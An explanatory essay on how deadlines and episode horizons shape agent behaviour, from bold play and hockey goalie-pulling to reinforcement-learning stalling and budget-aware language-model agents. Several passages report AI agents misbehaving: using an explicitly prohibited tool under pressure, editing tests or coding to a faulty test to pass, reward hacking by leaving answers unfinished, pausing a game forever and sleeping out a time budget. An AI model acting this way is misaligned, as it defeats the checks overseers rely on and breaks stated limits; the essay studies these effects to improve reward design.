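A trailing side can estimate how much risk to accept by treating the final margin as roughly normally distributed. If the margin has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of winning is about $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A team that expects to lose by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 4, wins 16% of the time. If it switches to a riskier strategy that loses by 5 on average but has a standard deviation of 8, it wins 27% of the time. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, develops a general method for calculating how much of its average score an underdog should give up for more variance. When $\mu$ is positive, extra variance lowers the chance of winning, so a leading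 side should reduce it, sometimes by doing as little as possible until time runs out.

### Bold play

A threshold can justify large gambles even without a time limit. In *How to gamble if you must* (1965), the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage considered a gambler who wants to reach a target and can stake any part of his money on bets at even odds. Each bet wins with a fixed probability below one half. If his money is a fraction $f$ of the target, the best strategy is to stake

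$$\min\{f,\ 1-f\}$$

on every bet, which means everything he has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. They called this bold play.

A gambler holds 5 coins, needs 10 and wins each bet with probability 0.45. Staking everything at once, known as bold play, succeeds 45% of the time. Staking one coin at a time succeeds only 27% of the time, because each bet loses money on average and this plan requires many more bets. The result depends on the rules. Schweinsberg's *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* proves that the natural version of bold play is not optimal for certain limits on the stake, and notes that it can also fail to be optimal if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has.

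A deadline can make bold play the best strategy even when the odds favour the gambler. If he has 5 coins, needs 10, and wins each bet with probability 0.55, betting one coin at a time reaches the target 73% of the time when there is no limit on the number of bets. With only one bet left, he has to stake all 5 coins to have any chance, and he succeeds 55% of the time.

### Pulling the goalie

Ice hockey provides a human example, as a team that is behind late in a game often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) estimated the effect from the 2015–16 season of the NHL, the main North American league. With both goalies in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Pulling the goalie raises the trailing team's chance to 1.97%, but raises its opponent's to 4.30%. This worsens the trailing team's expected goal difference,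 but it can still be the right move because a team gets no league points for losing, whether by one goal or by five.

On these figures, a team that pulls its goalie with 100 seconds left has a 15% chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out, compared with 6% if it leaves him in. With unlimited time, one team would eventually score, and a team with an empty net would get that goal only 31% of the time, compared with 50% if it kept its goalie. So pulling the goalie helps only when time is short. Asness and Brown used backward induction in ten-second steps to find when it starts to help. A team that is one goal down should pull its goalie with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 13 minutes left.

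Coaches do make this move, but much later. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) found that teams pulled their goalie in 98% of the games in which they were behind during the last two minutes. After pulling the goalie, teams one goal down avoided defeat in regulation time about 15% of the time, which matches the calculation above, and teams two goals down did so about 1% of the time. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022), teams one goal down pulled their goalie with an average of 73 seconds left in 2013–14 and 97 seconds left in 2021. Colorado's coach, Jared Bednar, reasoned that teams losing by three "might as well lose by four."

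The best time to pull the goalie depends on the model. For a one-goal deficit, most of the earlier studies that Asness and Brown review put it at about one and a half to four minutes before the end, partly because they used data from years with more scoring. But in all of them, the best time was earlier than was usual. Asness and Brown suggest that coaches wait because critics punish them more harshly for an unusual decision that fails than for an ordinary defeat. If so, coaches also respond to what happens to their jobs after the game, which the league table doesn't record.

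### Deadlines and language-model agents

Researchers have looked for similar behaviour in language models. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks with two tools: a safe one, which always returned an error, and one that the instructions explicitly prohibited. Agents that did not finish received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Averaged over all models and the six kinds of pressure, agents used the prohibited tool in 46.9% of scenarios.

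That figure does not measure the effect of a deadline, because only one of the six kinds of pressure concerned time. The time-pressure messages also became more urgent, threatened worse consequences and came from more senior people. An agent counted as misbehaving if it used the prohibited tool at any point, so longer runs gave it more chances to do so. An experiment that changed only the remaining time would be much more informative.

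Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, asked seven models what they would do in workplace dilemmas at five levels of pressure. The lowest level was no pressure, the next was a deadline, and the highest was a threat of shutdown. Each step up raised the odds of choosing a shortcut by 40%, but nearly all the shortcuts came from models told to assume human impulses. The models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when answering as themselves. In a second study, models worked on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one test contradicted the written specification. The effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the pressure in that study came from repeated failure or threatened shutdown, not from a deadline.

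*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing poker generally took fewer risks as the compulsory bets rose. This is a reason not to assume that every kind of pressure makes language models reckless, although higher stakes are not the same as less time.

### Is the gamble a mistake?

A late gamble is correct if the score measures everything the task's designers care about. Pulling the goalie is correct because the league awards points for the result, the game really ends, and both teams start level in the next one. The Hopper's leap is also correct if the aim is to cover the greatest distance in 300 steps. If somebody wants to use the robot again at step 301, the leap is wrong, but the fault lies in the scoring, because the agent did what earned the most reward.

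Designers also need to check that a reward threshold reflects a real difference in value. Suppose a delivery company gives drivers no credit for a parcel that arrives even a minute late. Drivers then have an incentive to speed when they are about to miss the deadline, and no incentive to deliver the parcel once they have missed it. The deadline is a bad target if customers would hardly notice the extra minute.

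Ozer and Nti gave agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. The agents were told to follow the specification, but also that only passing every test would count. Three of the five models cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes, by editing the tests or writing code to satisfy the faulty one. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence stating that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, none of the seven models they tried cheated in any of the 280 episodes. Much of the original cheating therefore reflected the conflict in the task.

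### Giving the final state a value

The most direct remedy is a terminal value, a number added at the end of the episode to represent how good the final state is. Backward induction then starts from this number instead of zero. In the Queue of Cars, let $u$ be the value of an undamaged car still in the last slot at the timeout. With one step left, waiting is worth $0.5 + 0.5u$ and overtaking is worth $0.8 + 0.1u$, so waiting is better whenever $u$ is above 0.75. If arriving slightly late is worth 0.9 times as much as arriving on time, the agent in the last slot has no reason to overtake at any step.

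If the terminal value equals the optimal value of continuing forever, the end of the horizon no longer affects which actions are optimal. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) uses this for trucks that replan at every step over a short horizon. With the exact value at the end of the plan, even a one-step plan gives the best long-run action. Partial-episode bootstrapping applies the same idea during training.

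Designers usually have to estimate the terminal value. The truck paper argues that planning a few steps ahead corrects much of the error in this estimate, but *Filter-Aware Model-Predictive Control* (2023) warns that a short plan can perform badly if the estimate is imperfect. The problem is harder with a fixed stop than it is for the trucks, which always plan the same number of steps ahead. An agent at its last step has only one action left to plan, so an error in the terminal value can directly change what it does. A crude terminal value can also fail to prevent reckless actions. If the Hopper gets a bonus for being upright at step 300, it can still leap, as long as it starts to topple late enough. The value would have to account for its speed and balance as well as its height.

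A threshold reward is already a kind of terminal value because it depends entirely on the final score. The remedy in that case is partial credit. In the two-point test, the agent with no points and one step left takes the sure point if a single point is worth more than 0.3 of a pass. But partial credit changes the objective, and an agent trained with it will pass less often in a test that requires two points.

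### Limiting risk at every step

A designer can instead limit how much risk the agent may take. The effect depends on whether the limit applies to the whole episode or to each step. When the car is in the last slot with two steps left, its best plan is to wait one step and then overtake if it is still there. It has to overtake only half the time, so the plan's total chance of a crash is 5%. A 5% limit on the whole episode therefore still allows the agent to overtake on the last step.

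A 5% limit on crash risk at each step prevents the agent from always overtaking, but it can still overtake with probability one half. This lowers its chance of success at the last step from 80% to 65%. Since $V$ is now below 0.75, taking some risk at the first step becomes worthwhile too. The agent's best policy is to overtake with probability one half at both steps, which reaches the exit 84.5% of the time, compared with 90% without the limit. Although the limit makes the last step safer, it raises the chance of a crash over the whole episode from 5% to 6.5%.

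A strict enough limit on risk can prevent reckless final actions, but it also forbids gambles that are worth taking. Small risks also add up, so a 5% chance of a crash at each of 100 steps makes a crash almost certain. A limit on accidents before the timeout would not stop the Hopper robot from leaping at the end of an episode, because it falls after the timeout. The constraint has to cover states where a fall is already unavoidable, which requires a way to predict them.

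### Scoring past the end

The designer can also keep the simulation running and include what happens next in the objective. *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on robots that learn to reach goals, describes a humanoid that lunged at its target and fell over on arrival, because the original objective counted only the time until it first got there. The revised objective requires the robot to match the goal for several steps in a row. Passing through the target area no longer counts as success, so the robot does better if it slows down and stays on its feet.

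Extending the Hopper's episode from 300 to 350 steps would just move the leap to step 350. The extra steps help if the designer stops counting distance at step 300 and only takes off points for any fall in the next 50. A leap at step 300 would then lose points for the fall that follows, and a leap at step 350 would earn nothing. The check still has to last long enough for the damage to appear, because a robot can stay upright for 50 steps with a joint that will break on the hundredth.

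## Why do agents stall until the time runs out?

The Hopper's final leap increases its reward because the episode ends before the robot falls. The same cut-off can also make stalling worthwhile, because the agent receives no penalty for a failure that hasn't happened by the timeout. If trying would lose points on average, the agent's best policy is to wait for the end.

### When waiting beats trying

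Suppose an agent can make one attempt at a task. Success pays $R$ and has probability $p$, failure costs $L$, and a timeout pays 0. An attempt is worth $pR - (1-p)L$ on average, so an agent that can wait never tries when

$$pR < (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{L}{R+L}$$

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a room. It gets 10 points for delivering the cup, loses 10 for dropping it, and succeeds 40% of the time. An attempt is worth $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$ points on average, so the robot should leave the cup alone. This doesn't depend on how many steps are left, so it is true throughout the episode.

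If the robot succeeded 60% of the time, an attempt would be worth 2 points on average. Without a discount, the attempt would be worth the same at any time, so the robot could idle for most of the episode and start at the last possible moment. A discount gives it a reason to start early, but also reduces the weight of later losses. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a loss of 10 that is ten steps away counts as only 3.5, so an agent that can't avoid a loss benefits from delaying it.

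Language models face a similar choice when they can answer "I don't know". A common scoring scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that under this scheme a model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below one half. Early in training most of its attempts are wrong, so abstaining scores better, and *KARL* (2026) describes how the model may then abstain every time. Training compares several responses to the same question, so if they are all abstentions, they all get the same score and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several groups have run into this "abstention trap". The robot has the same problem, since it never gets the practice that might raise its success rate from 40% to 90%.

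### Putting a price on time

A designer can discourage waiting by giving a small penalty $c$ at every step. Suppose the episode lasts 100 steps, carrying the cup takes 20 steps, and any accident happens as the robot sets the cup down. The robot can also end the episode on the first step by knocking the cup over, for the usual penalty of 10 points.

| Cost per step | Leave the cup | Carry it | Knock it over at once | Best choice |
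|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −10 | leave it |
| 0.01 | −1 | −2.2 | −10.01 | leave it |
| 0.1 | −10 | −4 | −10.1 | carry it |
| 0.5 | −50 | −12 | −10.5 | knock it over |

The robot carries the cup only if the penalty per step is between 0.025 and about 0.42. Below that range it stalls, and above it, failing quickly loses fewer points than a serious attempt. The range also depends on the time left. At a penalty of 0.1, carrying the cup loses 4 points in total, while waiting loses 0.1 points for each remaining step, so the robot should wait again when fewer than 40 steps are left.

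*FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a small coding model with a reward that penalizes length only when the model succeeds. A successful run of $n$ tokens scores 1 if $n \le N$ and $1 - \alpha\ln(n/N)$ if it is longer, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. A failed run scores the same whatever its length, so the model gains nothing by giving up early.

### Scoring the timeout

The designer can instead penalize the timeout. With a penalty of $K$, the agent should try whenever $pR - (1-p)L > -K$, so any penalty above 2 gets the robot to pick up the cup. If the penalty for a timeout is as large as the one for a failure, the agent should try even when its chance of success is tiny, because failing is no worse than timing out. This stops the stalling but brings back the reckless last-minute gambles of the previous section, so it is a poor choice if a failed attempt does real damage.

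Developers of language models have to decide how to score answers cut off by the length limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares several options for a model that solves mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Normally an unfinished answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one. When the developers left unfinished answers out of the training update, the model's finished answers became more accurate, but the share of unfinished answers rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this apparent reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task better. Only finished answers could count against the model, so on a hard problem it was safer to keep writing. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, where few answers were cut off, the model was no more accurate than one trained with the normal scoring.

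In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in coding models. Answers grew towards the limit faster when they excused more unfinished answers, though excusing 30% of the eligible ones had about as much effect as excusing all of them. Longer answers don't prove stalling, since harder problems can need more reasoning and excusing unfinished answers also removes a reason to be brief.

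There is a case for not penalising unfinished answers when the limit is tight, because some would have been right if the model had been allowed to finish. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that penalising them made training noisier and that excusing them helped stabilise it. In the last stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model did better and wrote more concisely when unfinished answers were penalised. This fits the distinction between a limit that belongs to the task and one that only keeps training manageable. Reaching a generous limit is better evidence that the model has failed than reaching a tight one.

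*Timely Machine* (2026) trains language models to work within a time budget $T_{\max}$ and scores a timeout below an honest failure. An agent that runs over time gets 0, one that finishes on time but fails gets a small fixed reward, and one that succeeds gets that reward plus its score and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to

$$U(t) = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

for an agent that finishes at time $t$ within the budget. Running out the clock on a failed attempt therefore doesn't pay. But the bonus grows with the time used, so an agent that finds a good answer halfway through gets only 71% of it and can get nearly all of it by waiting. Some language-model agents that have been asked to work for a set time do simply sleep until it has passed.

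### When staying alive pays

Suppose a designer adds a constant $b$ to the reward at every step. If every episode lasts exactly $T$ steps, each policy's undiscounted total reward changes by $bT$, so the best policy stays the same. If the agent can hasten or delay the end of the episode, a positive $b$ favours longer episodes and a negative $b$ favours shorter ones.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the time limit or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long episodes scores well on the first task and badly on the second, even if it has learned nothing.

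Such a bias can enter unnoticed when the algorithm learns the reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates how likely it is that each action came from an expert, and the agent earns reward for resembling the expert. One common formula makes this reward positive at every step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) works through a case in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The two moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48, for a total of 0.77 with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that goes back to state 1 once before finishing gets a higher total, 1.06, because it collects the first reward twice, even though the step back earns almost nothing.

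In the same paper, an untrained classifier gave every action the same positive reward. With this reward and no expert demonstrations, a Hopper agent reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is much of the task. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Another common formula makes every reward negative, which encourages agents to end the episode early. The paper's remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of assuming that it is zero.

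Designers of walking robots often add a survival bonus, and *HuMBLE* (2026) still uses one to train a humanoid. The bonus discourages the robot from falling, but it also rewards standing still. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that a standard simulated humanoid gets 5 points for every step it stays on its feet, so one that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000, while an earlier paper had used 2,500 as its benchmark for the same task. The 2018 paper's method, which tries random changes to a simple policy, found policies that stood still for the whole episode. Subtracting the bonus during training solved the problem.

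*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that removing the bonus can also cause problems. It trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then tested it without any bonus. The robot fell forward when trained with no bonus, balanced but never took a step when trained with a bonus of 5, and did best when trained with a bonus of 1. The two papers used different learning methods, so the right bonus seems to depend on the learning method as well as the robot.

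A robot may also stand still because it can't observe how much time is left. The time-unaware Hopper that Pardo and colleagues trained without a discount stood still, while the time-aware one hopped forward under the same reward, so the survival bonus alone doesn't explain the stalling. Without knowing the time left, the agent had trouble judging which hops were worth making, and standing still earned it the bonus anyway.

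### A paused game of Tetris

Playfun, a program written in 2013 to play old Nintendo games, stalled in another way. It recorded a person playing and looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise. It then tried many sequences of button presses and chose those that raised these numbers most.

Playfun stacked Tetris pieces badly, probably because every piece it placed earned a few points straight away. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. This matches the stalling condition, since its chance of surviving another piece was close to zero, losing looked bad, and pausing carried no penalty. Pausing may even have acted as a small survival bonus, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, probably kept rising.

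In another game, Bubble Bobble, playfun paused for about a thousand frames when it was in trouble, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. It considered only a limited number of futures at a time, and the pause let it search more of them until it found a good one. Waiting was useful there because it improved the chance of success, which the simple stalling condition treats as fixed.

### The horizon effect in chess

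Chess programs can also delay a loss for no good reason. They can't search to the end of the game, so they look a certain number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning from the position they reach. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) named the errors caused by this cutoff the horizon effect.

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells Berliner's classic example, in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop and the program playing White searches three half-moves ahead. If the bishop retreats at once, Black advances a pawn, and the search shows that the bishop will be lost. The program then finds another line, in which White pushes a pawn to attack a knight, Black captures the pawn, and then the bishop retreats. This line uses up the three half-moves before Black can capture the bishop, so the program counts the bishop as safe. The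 threat remains on the next turn, and the program may give up something else to delay it again. Programs of the time sometimes did this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one.

The horizon effect in chess differs from stalling because the horizon limits how far the planner looks ahead and doesn't end the task. The robot that leaves its cup alone never drops it, because the episode really ends. In chess, the game goes on and the horizon moves forward with every turn. A bishop is usually worth about three pawns, so a program that gives up a pawn to delay losing a bishop, then loses the bishop anyway, has lost the equivalent of four pawns instead of three. Giving up the pawn would make sense if the game really stopped before Black could take the bishop. The receding-horizon agent in the Last Moment problem makes a related mistake, since it keeps planning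 to jump later and never does.

The remedies differ too. A chess program improves if it searches further or judges the final position better. One early fix extended the most promising line by two half-moves to check whether the threat had gone, but this missed threats that took longer to carry out. Marsland's 1992 encyclopedia article, which the Chess Programming Wiki quotes, still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect. Looking further ahead would not help the robot with the cup, because its prediction is already correct. The robot would move only if the scoring or its chance of success changed.

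### Doing nothing for a good reason

An agent that stands still may be acting correctly rather than stalling. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, a time-aware agent with no prize within reach is right to stay put, because moving would only lose points. If an attempt might succeed, whether the agent should try depends on what success and failure are worth to the designer. Suppose delivering the cup is worth 10, replacing it costs 2, and the robot has a 40% chance of success. An attempt is then worth $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 2 = 2.8$ to the designer, and a robot that refuses because its score deducts 10 for a spill is stalling. If a spill would ruin equipment worth 10, the robot is right to leave the cup alone.

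Some tasks also include periods when there is nothing useful to do. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained agents to wait as much as possible without lowering their task score. In one task, an agent had to put onions in a pot, wait 18 steps for the soup to cook and then serve it, losing 1 point per step. The agent learned to commit to long waits during which it stopped observing and making decisions. In some tasks, agents waited for more than half the time without doing worse. In another, where a car had to build up momentum to climb a hill, even short waits hurt performance. The per-step penalty makes harmless waiting easy to tell apart from stalling, which would delay the finish and so lower the score.

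Seeing the clock affects these cases differently. It helps an agent recognise when too little time remains to reach a goal; in the gridworld, the agent without a clock always set off. It doesn't remove the incentive to stall in the basic case, where an attempt has a lower expected return than stalling however much time is left. With a penalty for each step, it lets the robot carry the cup early in the episode but not when fewer than 40 steps remain. If an attempt is worth making, the agent can also use the clock to delay it until the last moment that leaves enough time.

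## What happens when the horizon differs from the one in training?

A robot that waits until the last possible moment to pick up its cup may mistime the pickup if an episode is longer or shorter than the ones it trained on. How much the difference matters depends on what the robot's clock measures.

### Which clock transfers

Suppose an agent trained on the Last Moment problem in ten-step episodes learns to wait for nine steps and then jump, for a total reward of 1. Its designer then runs it for 20 steps.

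If the agent's input is the elapsed time, it jumps at step 10 as before, earns 1, and then spends ten steps in the trap, for a total of −9. If the input is the remaining time, the clock starts at 20, and the agent can wait until it reaches 1 before jumping. If the input is the fraction of the episode left, the agent jumps when a tenth remains, as it learned to do in training, which is one step too early in a 20-step episode.

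| Clock (trained on 10 steps) | Score in 5 steps | In 10 | In 20 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | −9 | −89 |
| Fraction left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| Remaining time, if the agent waits at unfamiliar readings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A policy based on the remaining time transfers to a different horizon because the ten decision rules for a ten-step episode are also the last ten for a 20-step episode.

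The agent still has no rules for 11 to 20 steps left. A neural network will produce some action at these clock readings, but that action was not tested in training. If the designer scales the clock so that 0 to 10 steps become −1 to 1, 20 steps become 3. A network that happens to jump at 3 scores −18.

One fix for an agent trained on ten-step episodes is to cap its clock at 10, so that it treats any longer time as ten steps left. This works only if the best action stays the same when more than ten steps are left. In Feinberg and Huang's choice between a lump sum of 8 and a steady income, the best action changes at 22 steps. An agent trained on ten steps would learn to take the lump sum, and with a capped clock it would still take it with 30 steps left, when the income is worth 8.58.

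### Hopping for a million steps

The Hopper experiments show both good and bad transfer. Pardo and colleagues trained a time-aware robot on 300-step episodes, and it would generally fall after its final leap if the simulation continued. An operator could try holding the robot's remaining-time input at 300 so that the end never seems to approach, but Pardo and colleagues did not test this.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" describes a simulated robot, trained with partial-episode bootstrapping, that hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. Its policy did not receive the time as an input, so it could not time a leap for the end of an episode. The paper gives the training limit as 200 steps in its introduction and 300 in its account of the experiment. In either case, the test lasted more than 3,000 times as long as a training episode.

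This method also scored higher than standard PPO on both the Hopper and a two-legged walker. But these scores used a discount factor of 0.99, so rewards after step 300 could make up only about 5% of the total. The million-step run is much better evidence that the policy can keep going for a long time.

In the Infinite Cube Pusher task, agents trained in 50-step episodes and were then tested for 1,000 steps. The agent that bootstrapped at resets reached far more targets than the standard agent.

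An agent can learn a long plan from short episodes. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, an agent trained on three-step episodes with bootstrapping at timeouts learned to head for the larger prize even from cells more than three steps away. It learned the value of cells near the prize in some episodes, and learned in others that it could reach those cells from further away. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a related property in agents that navigate to goals. If a policy is as successful when given a distant goal directly as when given a series of waypoints, it can use what it learned from nearby goals to reach distant ones.

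These methods still depend on the later part of a long run resembling something from training, as it does when a hopping robot repeats the same movements or the cube stays within the same walls.

### Language models past their token limit

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that can arise when a language model is given a higher token limit than it had in training. In training, the model earns a reward only if it finishes within the limit, so it may learn to stop near that point even when a problem needs more work. If it continues, it has to build on a longer text than any it encountered in training, and its reasoning often becomes repetitive.

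According to Wu and colleagues, earlier training methods let models keep improving up to about three or four times the training limit. *e3* (2025) found almost no gain when existing reasoning models were given 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000.

Wu and colleagues' solution is to keep each stretch of reasoning short. The model reasons up to a limit, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs and discards the rest. It then starts again from the problem and the summary. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. The summaries helped even before this training, so training alone does not explain the result.

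Giving an agent more steps doesn't always improve its score. *UltraHorizon* (2025) tested the language model GLM-4.5 on three exploration tasks, with 32 runs at each step limit. In one task, its average score peaked at 7.30 with a limit of 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In another, it did best with the shortest limit, 25 steps.

An agent may also fail to use the extra time. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, gave a web-browsing agent 30 steps for tasks that mostly need about six. When they asked it to reconsider after it said it had finished, its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%. Asking too many times sometimes made it replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

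### When the episode is shorter

A shorter episode is easier for an agent that sees the remaining time, because every clock value came up in training. But the agent may rarely have seen the starting state with so little time left. Suppose a car always starts nine slots from the exit with 30 steps left. It will rarely still be nine slots away with ten steps left, so the agent gets little practice for a ten-step episode that starts there. Varying the starting position during training helps.

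An agent trained for an endless task can pursue a reward it doesn't have time to reach. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the agent that always heads for the larger prize would do so even if it started in the cell next to the smaller one. If it had only three steps and the larger prize was out of reach, it would lose 3 points instead of gaining 19 by taking the smaller one.

Training for distant goals can make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) tested this by varying the distance to the training goals while keeping the final task fixed. During the test, a planner supplied subgoals at a constant distance. Longer training horizons could still harm the policy's performance, although the effect was milder for policies trained by reinforcement learning and also depended on factors other than distance.

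### Training on many horizons

A designer can prepare an agent for different time limits by varying the limit across training episodes and giving the policy the remaining time. The agent then practises starting episodes with both short and long limits. Such a policy is horizon-conditioned, meaning its actions depend on the horizon it receives as input.

*Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023) made a recorded player's actions easier to predict by using the number of steps left until the player reached a goal. During actual play, this number isn't known in advance, so a second network has to estimate it. A task with a stated time limit doesn't need this estimate.

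The order of the training horizons can matter too. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) found that language-model agents that began training with many turns often wasted them, and their training could collapse. Agents that always had few turns did not explore enough. Its training therefore starts with a low turn limit and raises it in stages. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) points out that a schedule that can only rise cannot correct a first limit that is too long, and reports diminishing returns from longer limits.

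### Lamb and colleagues' budget experiments

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents to work within whatever budget the user sets. They add the remaining budget $b_t$ to the state and reduce it by the cost of each action:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$$

The cost $\kappa(a_t)$ can be one step, the number of tokens the agent writes, or the number of calls it makes to other software. For a step budget, $b_t$ is the remaining time. The agent receives its total budget at the start and its remaining budget after every turn, both in plain words. In most versions, the agent can exceed its budget during training, which makes $b_t$ negative. It can then continue until it finishes or reaches a separate limit of 40 or 50 turns.

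The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent writes Python code to carry out tasks in simulated apps, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. Each agent was trained in one environment with one kind of budget, set at six sizes. For the larger model in AppWorld, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

The experiments compare eleven training objectives. In the table, $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $x$ is the overspend as a fraction of the budget, so $x = 0.1$ means 10% over. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. $\Lambda$ is a learned penalty weight, which rises for any budget that the agent exceeds more than 5% of the time. The last two columns show how often each objective had the highest rate of success within budget, and how far below the highest rate it was on average. They cover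 eight experiments, four for each model size (three kinds of budget in AppWorld and one in BabyAI).

| Objective | Score within budget | Score over budget | Best (% of budgets) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success alone | $R$ | $R$ | not ranked | not ranked |
| Trunc | $R$ | episode stops at the budget | 6.6 | 7.56 |
| Gate | $R$ | $0$ | 12.4 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | $R$ | $-1$ | 16.1 | 6.00 |
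| Rate | $R$ | $R - \Lambda$ | 3.1 | 7.46 |
| Linear-Mag | $R$ | $R - \tfrac12\min(x,1)$ | 3.1 | 14.01 |
| Dual | $R$ | $R - \tfrac12\min(x,1) - \Lambda$ | 10.8 | 2.92 |
| Exp-Mag | $R$ | $R\,e^{-2x}$ | 7.8 | 4.32 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R$ | $R + 1 - 2\sigma(2x)$ | 20.1 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | $R - \sigma(2x)$ | $R - \sigma(2x)$ | 14.0 | 4.31 |
| Linear-Cost | $R - \tfrac12(1+x)$ | $R - \min(1, \tfrac12(1+x))$ | 11.6 | 3.75 |

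Telling agents their step budget was not enough to make them keep to it. With a budget of 36 steps, the original 9-billion-parameter model finished only 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the 4-billion-parameter model finished 19%. Agents trained on task success alone did better, but the number of steps they used changed little with the stated budget, as one would expect, since their reward did not depend on keeping to it. The stronger budget-based objectives improved both success within budget and how often the agents kept to it.

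Three of the better-performing versions of the larger model also made more software calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with ten steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The agent trained on task success alone made about one call per step throughout, although its instructions also advised it to combine calls.

The size and shape of the penalty help explain the ranking. Under Linear-Mag, a success that runs 10% over budget still scores 0.95, although it is worthless to a user who enforces the limit. Under Gate-Neg, the risk of scoring −1 means that an agent choosing between stopping and making a final attempt should make the attempt only if it has at least an even chance of finishing in time. Gate-Neg agents generally kept to their budgets most often, but this caution probably made them give up some successes.

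Trunc is the closest to an ordinary time limit, but it did worse than Gate, which lets an agent that overspends finish the task but gives it no reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the extra steps provide useful training data. Dual's advantage over Rate has a similar explanation. If every attempt at a task fails and overspends, Rate gives them all the same score, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them. Dual also accounts for how much each attempt overspent.

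The improvements extended to budgets not used in training. In AppWorld, the agents were tested with budgets from 4 to 36 steps. On a harder set of tasks with unfamiliar apps, the larger model's success within budget kept rising beyond 29 steps, its largest training budget. Lamb and colleagues then tested the AppWorld agents, without further training, on ASTRA, a different benchmark for personal assistants. Its 3,116 scenarios had budgets of 2 to 14 steps, many of them shorter than any budget used in training. The stronger agents generally succeeded within budget more often than both the original models and those trained on task success alone. Success rose with the budget at first and then levelled off.

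ASTRA used the same Python interface as AppWorld, which made the transfer easier. Most comparisons also used only one training run per objective. When Lamb and colleagues repeated Linear-Mag with two more random seeds, the results differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets, so the small gaps between the leading objectives are not enough to rank them reliably. Every agent sometimes exceeded its budget, so a strict limit still needs an external cutoff.

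### When nobody knows the horizon

An anytime algorithm does not need to know when the task will end. Researchers often study such algorithms in bandit problems, such as a gambler choosing how to divide his pulls among several slot machines. Regret is the expected reward the gambler loses by not always playing the best machine.

The doubling trick turns an algorithm that needs a known horizon into an anytime one. The learner guesses a horizon and runs the algorithm for that long. If the task continues, it doubles the guess and starts again, forgetting what it has learned. Suppose the original algorithm has a regret of at most $c\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. With runs of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^k$ steps, the total is at most

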